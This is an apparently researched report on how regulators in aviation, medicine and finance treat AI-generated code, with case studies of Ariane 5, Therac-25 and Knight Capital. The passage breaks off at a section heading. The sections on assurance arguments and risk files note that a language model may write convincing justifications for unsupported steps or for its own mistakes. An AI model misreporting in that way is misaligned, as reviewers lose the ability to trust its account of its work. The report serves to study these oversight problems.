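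If a model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may not be independent, because separately generated programs can share mistakes, as Ron and colleagues found. EASA doesn't say in its paper whether one AI tool can count as an independent check on another, so a cautious manufacturer would assume that it can't.

### Two kinds of AI in aviation

Most of what regulators have published about AI concerns neural networks that run on the aircraft, which are a different problem from models that write code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why DO-178C works badly for these networks. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is no line of code to link to a requirement. Structural coverage is useless too, because a single test can exercise the whole network.

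EASA's initial policy was to refuse machine learning in any component at level A or B. The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The software is level D, since a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

None of this rules out generated code. `extend_flaps` is ordinary C whether a person or a model wrote it, and reviewers can read it, trace it and measure its test coverage. A model could therefore write level A software, even though EASA wouldn't initially have accepted the model itself as a component at that level. The distinction makes sense because the code stays the same after engineers have checked it.

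EASA's most recent guidance is still mainly about AI in operation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI for comment until 12 August. The new issue covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and systems that work with a remote human supervisor or none. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it also covers large language models, with strict limits on how critical their role can be. Instead of traceability, it relies on a precise description of the conditions that the AI can handle. This approach is sensible for a neural network, but it would be a step down for generated code, which can be traced.

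EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation. EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Publication is planned for the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems. Zietsman says the standard will require records of data and models instead of code tracing, and statistical limits instead of exact behaviour, so it too is meant for learned systems. The ELISA slides also list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. This is more relevant to generated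 code, but it isn't specific to aviation.

On generated code, the FAA's roadmap says companies are responsible for their products and for the evidence that they comply, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". It also makes research into language models for software development, testing and traceability a high priority. The FAA suggests that models might do this work more dependably than people, but warns that they can produce false material or miss some of the criteria. It planned to draft a policy by the end of 2024 that would tell companies to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing documents, and to discuss it with the agency early.

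These statements about responsibility and plans for research don't amount to a rule on generated code. The roadmap also notes that conventional methods assume "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". This assumption is presented as a problem for learned systems, but it could easily become one for ordinary code if the designer's role were to approve what a model wrote.

### A missing reason on Ariane 5

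On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight because of a fault in reused, human-written code. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a single unprotected instruction and reports that no justification for leaving it unprotected was found directly in the source code.

Ariane 5 had two identical navigation units, one active and one backup, with software that came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. This software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The main computer then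 read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer was supposed to use no more than 80% of its capacity, and because they reasoned that these values either had physical limits or would stay well within range. Several of the project's partners had agreed to this decision.

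But the board found no reference to that justification in the source code. Because there was so much documentation, the board wrote, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The board doesn't name a document where an outsider could have found the assumption.

The engineers' assumption that the variable would stay in range was true of Ariane 4, whose flight path couldn't produce such a large value, but false of Ariane 5. The usual summary stops there, but the reasoning behind the assumption was also weak. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check the three unprotected variables, and concluded that the engineers hadn't fully understood what values this one could take after lift-off. If they had needed to write next to the line of code why the variable would stay in range, they might have noticed that they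 couldn't explain it.

The function that failed was meant to align the navigation unit before launch, and it was doing nothing useful when it failed. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, after a last-moment hold, the countdown could restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

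Testing might have saved the rocket without any record of reasons. The board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one because the partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's specification, so the unit could have met its specification in every test and still failed in flight. Engineers attempting a formal proof would have had to state a limit for the value being converted before they could continue. The accident is as much an argument for realistic tests as for recorded reasons, but engineers needed to know what the code assumed to see which test was missing.

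The board praised the completeness and traceability of the project's documents, so a shortage of paperwork wasn't the problem either. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for justification documents to get the same attention as code, and for engineers to keep the two consistent. It also calls for reviews to include outsiders and examine the substance of the arguments, instead of confirming that somebody had done the checks. On the technical side, EASA's current guidance on DO-178C names arithmetic overflow as a foreseeable error and recommends that the requirements specify how the software will guard against it.

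A coding agent adapting the Ariane 4 software today would find four protected conversions and three unprotected ones, with no explanation for the difference. It could quickly protect all seven, which would have prevented the error. But this might also push the computer past its 80% workload limit, and the agent couldn't tell from the code that this limit was the reason three were left unprotected.

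### Letting a model write the justification

If the documents that justify a system's safety deserve as much attention as its code, companies will want models to write those too. Safety engineers often present their case as an assurance argument, a structured document that connects a claim, such as "the flaps cannot extend above 200 knots", to the evidence for it. Graydon and Lehman of NASA reviewed proposals to have language models write such arguments or look for flaws in them in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They concluded that researchers hadn't yet shown that this works well enough to rely on.

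Their caution seems right, because a model's explanation of its own code reveals little about where the code came from. Engineers learn about a system by trying to write its safety argument, and sometimes discover that they can't support a step. A model will usually produce a justification for that step anyway. If the Ariane engineers had asked a model to justify leaving the three variables unprotected, it could easily have written that the variables had a large safety margin, which the engineers already believed. Asking a model to attack an argument is less risky, because a person can check each objection and discard the bad ones. However, people may take a short list of objections as a sign that the argument is sound.

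### Driving on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes planned with Anthropic's Claude models. Human planners normally choose the points that the rover steers towards, but for these drives the models chose them from orbital images and height data, and wrote the drive commands. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did not need the models' reasons to check the work. Before sending anything to Mars, they ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

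The engineers also reviewed the route themselves. According to Anthropic, they made only minor changes, including one at a narrow passage where pictures from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed ripples in the sand more clearly. With those pictures, they could make the correction without knowing why the model had chosen its route.

This is close to what EASA means by full and independent checking, and it worked. The simulator didn't come from the model, so it was unlikely to share the model's mistakes. The commands were also unusually easy to check, because each set was for one drive over ground the engineers had already mapped, and nobody would have to maintain it afterwards. If the simulated rover reached the end safely, it hardly mattered why the route included a particular turn.

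Flight control software has to work for decades, in weather and with sensor faults that nobody can list in advance, and other engineers will modify it. A simulation can test only the situations someone thinks to include and the equipment someone connects. The Ariane team also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but they used software that imitated the navigation units instead of the real ones.

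## Medical software

In medicine, as in aviation, the records a manufacturer must keep depend on how much harm its software could do. The main standard is IEC 62304, *Medical device software*. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. It covers planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and release.

A real piece of generated code helps to show how the rules work. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write a set of medical calculators. One of them converts a dose of one steroid into the equivalent dose of another. To identify the steroid, it does roughly this:

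```python
if "cortisone" in name:
    return "cortisone"
elif "hydrocortisone" in name:
    return "hydrocortisone"
```

The word "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", so the program never gets to the second test and treats hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. In one test case, a patient was taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone. The calculator gave the equivalent dose of dexamethasone as 4.89 mg, 19% below the correct dose of 6.03 mg.

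### Three safety classes

IEC 62304 sorts software by the worst harm it could still contribute to once safeguards outside the software are in place. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, summarises the classes and the main records for each:

| Class | Worst harm | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Requirements, system tests, release |
| B | Injury, but not serious | The same, plus the architecture and tests of the parts and how they fit together |
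| C | Serious injury or death | The same, plus the detailed design |

If a manufacturer doesn't classify its software, class C applies.

A wrong steroid dose can be dangerous, so the calculator would probably start in class C. Safeguards outside the software can lower the class. The Johner Institute's examples include a motor that physically can't turn too fast, a second computer that checks the first, and a person who checks a value before anyone acts on it. A manufacturer might argue for a lower class because a pharmacist checks every conversion. It would have to show that this check works, usually by testing it with real users, which could be hard because 4.89 mg looks as plausible as 6.03 mg.

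Only class C requires a documented detailed design, the record closest to the code, where someone would explain how the calculator recognises a drug's name. The Johner Institute thinks manufacturers should work to class C even when a lower class applies, and describes the standard as "the lower limit of non-professionalism".

### Where manufacturers have to record reasons

A detailed design describes how code works, but not necessarily why. Reasons come in mainly through risk management, which has its own standard, ISO 14971. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) sets out the steps: identify the hazards in each use, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, compare that with the manufacturer's own limits, add controls, and rate the risk that remains. For the steroid calculator, one entry might look like this:

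| Step | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The program confuses two drugs with similar names |
| Harm | The patient gets too little of the new steroid |
| Severity and likelihood | Serious; likely whenever someone converts hydrocortisone |
| Control | Match the full name and reject anything unknown |
| Evidence for the control | Tests of every pair of drugs on the list |
| Remaining risk | A clinician selects the wrong drug |

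An engineer who later wanted the calculator to accept misspelt names would learn from this entry why it requires exact ones. A similar entry would show whether the cap in the infusion-pump routine was a safety limit or an accident.

But a line gets an entry only if somebody has connected it with a hazard, and some hazards can't be found by studying the dangerous calculation, such as the formula for a dose. *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* (2025), for example, describes an iPhone app for an insulin pump that drained the pump's battery and shut it down early, with 224 reported injuries.

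Models can draft the risk file as well as the code. *Vibe Medicine* describes agents that produce the whole risk table, and warns that errors in it can delay approval or expose the manufacturer to legal claims. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) argues that each generated hazard or control needs a link to its evidence, and that experts should inspect the evidence and record why they accepted it. This seems like the minimum a manufacturer should do, because a model can easily generate justifications for its own mistakes.

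### Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents, the best-known failure of medical software, show what an investigation is like without such records. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files.

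AECL and a French partner had based two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, on accelerators that could run without a computer. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe treatment. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and didn't duplicate all of this hardware. It also reused software from the earlier machines. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that some of the Therac-25's routines also ran on the Therac-20.

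One fatal timing fault arose because several parts of the program read and changed the same stored values without proper coordination. After an operator entered a treatment, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the type of treatment during those seconds, the correction appeared on the screen but part of the program did not register it, and the machine could fire with a dangerous mixture of settings. A tester who typed slowly or made no mistakes would never have triggered the fault.

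The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's years of safe treatment therefore didn't show that its software was safe on its own.

AECL's quality manager told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 900 hours, by the formula for failure-free testing. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

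It was very difficult to find out why the software was written the way it was. One programmer had written it in assembly language over several years, with very little documentation, and left AECL in 1986. In one lawsuit, none of the employees who testified could describe the programmer's education or experience, and the case settled before lawyers could question the programmer.

AECL also misdiagnosed the problem. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a faulty switch, modified the machines and told users the machines were now safer. Leveson and Turner report that the machine in Yakima, Washington, had received this modification before it overdosed a patient in December 1985.

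A note saying that a routine relied on hardware to stop a dangerous beam might have shown the engineers what they were giving up when they left the hardware out, though nobody knows whether anyone at AECL had ever thought of the routine in that way. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't unintentionally undo them. But they also warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. Hardware interlocks would have protected patients from the timing fault even if nobody had understood the code, and the 1987 redesign added some.

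The accidents aren't evidence of whether language models make more or fewer timing errors than people do, but they show that code written by a person can't always be explained. After the programmer left, the reasoning behind AECL's software was about as hard to recover as the reasoning behind a model's output.

Manufacturers may lower software's safety class because of safeguards outside it. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them. A manufacturer that relies on such a backup has to check whether it is really outside the software.

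### What regulators have said about generated code

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't appear to have issued a rule specifically on model-written device code, so its general software rules apply. Since 2 February 2026, these have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. According to the Johner Institute, the FDA expects manufacturers to create the full set of software documents whatever the risk, and the risk affects only how many of them they have to submit.

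Similarly, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a finished device's technical documentation to identify the main components and describe the software's design. A manufacturer that did not understand how its generated code fits together would struggle to write this documentation.

*Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the FDA's newest guidance on software tools, covers software that manufacturers use in their factories and quality systems, and includes AI tools among its examples. A manufacturer first decides what it will use the tool for, then asks whether a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, and tests more rigorously if so. In one example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is moderate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, and high if the software also does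 that check. By the same logic, a model that drafts test scripts for an engineer to review would need much less checking than an agent that decides alone whether finished pumps pass inspection.

The FDA's new guidance on production and quality system software states that it gives no recommendations on validating the software inside a device. For that, the FDA refers to its older guidance on software validation, where it warns that testing alone is often not enough to establish that software is fit for use. The new guidance covers tools that test factory software, but it has no equivalent of aviation's qualification levels for a model that writes the software inside a pump. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the previous version had also left unanswered some concerns about validating certain tools.

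Most of the FDA's recent activity on AI concerns devices that contain it. In 2026 the agency asked for comments by 19 October on how to regulate devices that contain generative AI. It recognised that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The older methods still suit the steroid calculator because its outputs are fixed, even though a model wrote it. The ten principles that the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published in 2021 also cover machine learning inside devices.

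*How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, argues that generated code can meet the existing rules. It points out that the FDA sees the documents, risk file and test evidence but never the code, and that human-written code doesn't comply by itself either. As precedents, it cites earlier changes that the FDA accepted, such as development in short cycles, but no approved devices with model-written code.

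Innolitics proposes treating a generated prototype as a black box. Engineers write down what it should do, analyse the hazards, and surround it with new code that rejects bad inputs and implausible outputs. They also link each requirement to a test. This could work well for crashes and corrupted data, but it would be less useful against the steroid error, because 4.89 mg is a believable dose. Requirements written after the prototype may also describe only what it already does, so a doctor or pharmacist would have to supply the correct conversions.

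### Studies of clinical code

The steroid calculator was one of 55 that GPT-5.5 wrote for Zhong and colleagues. Their system first looked up each formula on medical websites. GPT-5.5 then wrote a Python function, ran it on eight random examples with known answers, and had up to four rounds to repair it. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, instead had smaller open-weight models write a new program for every patient. Both groups used the same 1,100 test cases:

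| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's code, without look-up or repair | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.5's code, with look-up and repair | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B's code, written from the patient's notes alone | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own arithmetic, with formula and patient values supplied | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B's code, with formula and patient values supplied | 90.5% |
| Hand-written library, on the 440 cases it covers | 100% |

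GPT-5.5's calculators also received the correct patient values in these tests. When another model had to extract the values from the notes, accuracy fell to 86.7%. Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the 146 errors to misread notes and 66 to the calculators, including mistakes in rounding and dates. (The second figure is a little puzzling, because the same calculators made only 56 errors with the correct values.)

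The remaining errors show that passing eight examples guarantees little. If a fault affects one case in ten, eight random examples will all miss it 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Measuring structural coverage would have been a better check for the steroid calculator, because no test can reach its hydrocortisone branch.

On the cases both could answer, Qwen2.5-32B's programs were correct 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the hand-written library. Their errors included needless unit conversions and scores that were one step off in a table. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend a verified library where one exists, generated programs elsewhere, and no answer when neither is reliable. Regulators would probably treat a calculator that GPT-5.5 wrote once differently from a product that writes a new program for each patient. An engineer can review and document the calculator, but the product contains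 AI while it is in use, and nobody can inspect its programs beforehand.

These accuracy figures also depend on the benchmark's formulas. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared all 55 with the medical literature and flagged 16 because of doubts about their version, use or coefficients. Current guidelines have replaced four of them, but a program still has to reproduce the old formula to score a point, so code can be marked correct for implementing the wrong formula. The researchers argue that every calculator should take the source and version of its formula as explicit inputs, which amounts to asking for a recorded reason for the choice of formula.

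The benchmark's answer in the steroid example is 6.03 mg, but standard tables equate 20 mg of hydrocortisone with 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, which would make it 6.11 mg. The unexplained difference is consistent with rounding the ratio from 0.0375 to 0.037. It is harmless here, but a reviewer would still have to find out where it came from.

Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, went further and required a formal proof. They wanted to connect a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, to a network of other medical devices. OpenAI models wrote programs to translate the oximeter's readings into a standard format for health records, and a theorem prover checked that the output would always fit the format. Across ten runs, an average of 37.4% of the programs passed. The first success took about ten minutes and cost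 18 cents.

The proof is valid, but the published program would be unsafe to use without changes. It labels every reading with the patient "Patient/example" and the date 1 January 1970. The oximeter's data include neither a patient nor a time, but the output format requires both, so the model filled the gaps with constants. The program also ignores the oximeter's signal for whether a reading is valid. The input format allows oxygen levels from 88 to 100%, or the special value 127, which presumably means "no reading". The program would record this value as an oxygen level of 127%.

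The proof covers only readings that the input format allows, so it doesn't cover a patient whose oxygen falls to 80%. Samplawski and Cobb don't explain why the range starts at 88%. The work is a proof of concept, and other software could supply the patient and the time. But a hospital that relied on the words "formally verified" would need to know about all these assumptions.

### Hospital software outside the device rules

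Hospitals also run a lot of software that isn't a medical device, such as scripts that compile reports and changes to the forms in a record system. The device rules don't require a safety class or a risk file for these, so a generated script may go into use when the only evidence that it works is that it ran.

Under the US FDA's January 2026 guidance, the boundary depends partly on whether software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency has relaxed oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review. This makes sense if the screen shows the formula and the values, because a doctor who sees only "4.89 mg" cannot check how the software calculated it.

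Suppose a hospital analyst asks a model for a script that lists patients with poor kidney function, so that pharmacists can reduce their doses. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) includes a sample script for estimating kidney function that multiplies the result by 1.212 if the patient is Black. Newer formulas leave race out. If the analyst's script used the older formula and listed everyone with an estimate below 60, a Black patient with an estimate of 55 before the adjustment would have an adjusted estimate of 67 and be left off the list. The script would run without errors, and its arithmetic would be correct. A comment naming the formula and its year would give a pharmacist a chance to notice that the script used the older formula.

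Research code has similar problems. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites evaluations in which 32% to 93% of model-written statistical code was accurate, depending on the task and how precisely people described it. Simple summaries were nearly always right, while more complex analyses sometimes gave implausible results. Such errors can later affect patients through treatments that the research supports.

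The draft second edition of IEC 62304 may narrow the gap in the rules. It extends the standard to healthcare software more generally and replaces the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* says that the new edition may cover hospital information systems and is expected as early as late 2026. The Johner Institute reports that the committee still has to issue another draft after receiving nearly 1,500 comments, and that the edition may not be published until 2029.

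## Banking and trading software

A fault in banking or trading software usually costs people money, or access to their money, and seldom injures anyone. Financial regulators rely mostly on controls that limit the damage, records of what a company did, and named people who answer for it. They don't require the test coverage expected of flight software or the risk files expected of medical devices. Under such rules, a bank could run generated code that nobody can explain, as long as the controls around it work. In 2012 those controls failed at the American broker Knight Capital, and people had written the code that caused the damage.

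### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, sent customers' orders to exchanges, often splitting them into smaller ones. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the router malfunctioned.

Knight's engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which would start on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch the new code on, the engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

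Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had relied on a counter that added up the shares bought or sold so far and stopped the router when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. This sketch isn't Knight's code, but it shows the effect:

```python
# Before the counter moved
while filled < wanted:
    filled = filled + send_small_order()

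# After the counter moved
while filled < wanted:
    send_small_order()
```

In the lower version, nothing inside the loop changes `filled`, so if a customer wants 500 shares, the router sends small orders forever. The fault did no harm for seven years because Knight never ran the function.

In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On 1 August the seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million on them.

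From about 8:01 that morning, before trading went wrong, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The technology team later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

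### The notes that would have helped

A short note at any of three points could have made the accident less likely (the notes here are invented):

| Year | What Knight did | A note that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers | "Not in use. Retest before running." |
| 2005 | Moved the counter | "Power Peg needs this counter to know when to stop." |
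| 2012 | Reused the flag | "On any server with the old code, this flag starts Power Peg." |

The note about the counter gives a reason for code in the strict sense, because it explains why the counter was where it was. An engineer who had read it before moving the counter would have known that the move would break Power Peg. The reason is also a constraint, a type of reason that Sun and colleagues found in none of the 63 code changes they studied.

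The note about the flag would probably have helped most on the day. Whoever planned the new code knew that the flag had belonged to Power Peg, because that was why Knight meant to delete the old function. The people who took the new code off the seven servers apparently didn't know this, or didn't think of it under pressure. With the note, they would have had good reason to look for old code on the eighth server instead.

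There were also simpler remedies than recorded reasons. The SEC pointed to a second check of the installation, monitoring that included the emails, and a retest in 2005. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Those positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the router almost at once, even if nobody understood the code.

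A coding agent making the 2012 change today would probably search for other uses of the flag and find Power Peg. If it ran the old function in a test, the results might also show that the orders never stopped, but the code wouldn't show that a technician was going to miss a server.

### The American market access rule

Knight had broken a rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must also describe their controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

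The rule covers ordinary code indirectly, because it applies to orders whether a person or a model wrote the software that sent them. The SEC also found that Knight's controls were inadequate to "ensure the orderly deployment of new code" or to keep disused code from starting. A broker whose model wrote a faulty router would be in the same position as Knight, but the rule does not require the broker to know why the router's code is written as it is.

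A rule like this also depends on people imagining what could go wrong. When Knight checked whether it complied, its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could send bad orders too.

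### What European firms have to record

The EU's rules for automated trading are more specific about software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), often called RTS 6, requires firms to test trading algorithms away from live markets and to have somebody review every material change before it goes live. Firms must be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. They also need a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on, a control that would have limited Knight's losses.

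Firms must also record when each material change to their trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was, but they don't have to record the reason for it. For Knight's 2005 change, a date, two names and the words "moved the share counter" would apparently have been enough.

The names are valuable because an investigator can ask those people for the reason. With generated code, the firm would presumably name the engineer who gave the model the task, and that engineer may know only what they requested. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page by the body that oversees US brokers, lists a notice about registering people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms. A model can't register, so a broker would also have to decide whose work the algorithm is. An engineer who typed one sentence and approved the result would hardly be its designer,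 but the broker may have no better candidate to register.

RTS 6 requires firms to have enough staff with technical knowledge of their trading systems, and compliance staff must understand in general how the algorithms operate. A firm remains fully responsible for software it buys and needs enough documentation to meet that responsibility. A firm would therefore have difficulty complying if nobody on its staff could follow its trading algorithm, whoever wrote it. But staff could gain the required understanding by studying the finished code, without learning where a particular number in it came from.

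The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial companies' computer systems in general. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* explains that companies have to identify weaknesses in their systems, document what they do about them, and review the whole arrangement at least once a year. These requirements apply to AI systems as they do to other technology, so DORA also covers ordinary code that does routine work.

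Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has explicitly applied DORA to generated code. It issued guidance on AI for banks and insurers on 18 December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that BaFin calls for proper standards of development, documentation and change control for AI projects, including those outside the IT department. BaFin singles out AI-assisted code generation because generated code may contain vulnerabilities or hidden dependencies on other software. Including other departments is sensible, because an analyst with a chatbot can now write a program that a bank's IT staff never see.

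### When a bank has to justify its assumptions

American banking agencies ask for reasons more directly, but only for certain software. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The agencies define a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. An example is a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

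Suppose a language model writes these two lines as part of such a program:

```python
ratio = min(debt / income, 0.6)
chance = 1 / (1 + exp(4 - 8 * ratio))
```

A borrower earns $50,000 a year and owes $45,000, a ratio of 0.9. The program caps the ratio at 0.6 and calculates a 69% chance of default, rather than the 96% it would calculate without the cap. Under the guidance, a sound review includes assessing and documenting the program's main design choices, assumptions and judgements. Independent experts should also challenge them, so someone should ask why the cap is 0.6. That question is similar to the one about the pump's 999, and it applies whether a person or a language model wrote the two lines.

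A language model might put a similar cap, such as `min(amount, 5000)`, in a program that moves payments between accounts. The guidance wouldn't cover this cap because it excludes software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A customer who sent $8,000 could find that only $5,000 had arrived, and the bank might have no record of who chose the limit.

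The guidance also doesn't cover the language model itself. The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and left banks to decide on suitable controls. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents.

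Excluding ordinary software is understandable, because a bank couldn't formally review every line of code in its payment system. But a failure in that system can affect far more people at once than a poor estimate of one borrower's risk.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of outages hit American companies and government agencies. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November, and the FAA halted flights across the country on Friday. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts on Monday, and an internal network at the National Security Agency went down on Tuesday. Many people blamed AI, which could have meant several different things.

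Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had looked closely at the outages and that companies were patching vulnerabilities (repairing flaws in software already in use) on a much larger scale than before. Clayton also told a congressional committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Widespread patching is compatible with unrelated outages, since companies under the same pressure to patch can break different things in different ways.

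Companies and agencies gave varied causes. Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. Early reports attributed the aviation outage to a faulty router in Arkansas. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, cite later *New York Times* reporting that attributed it to newly installed fibre-optic cable.

The bank outages are harder to explain. JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said other banks' transactions were slow only when they involved Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). But *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that the bank outages and the one at the NSA were linked to botched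 patches for flaws that AI had found.

Other reports support this explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, describes a *Washington Sun* story in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same thing. Those three people and Warner's spokesperson may have relied on the same private conversations, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed the glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

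JPMorgan's account and the senator's could both be true, because a patch can introduce a bug or expose an old one. But JPMorgan's statement didn't mention a patch, so the link between patching and that outage comes from other people's accounts.

### How finding flaws can break software

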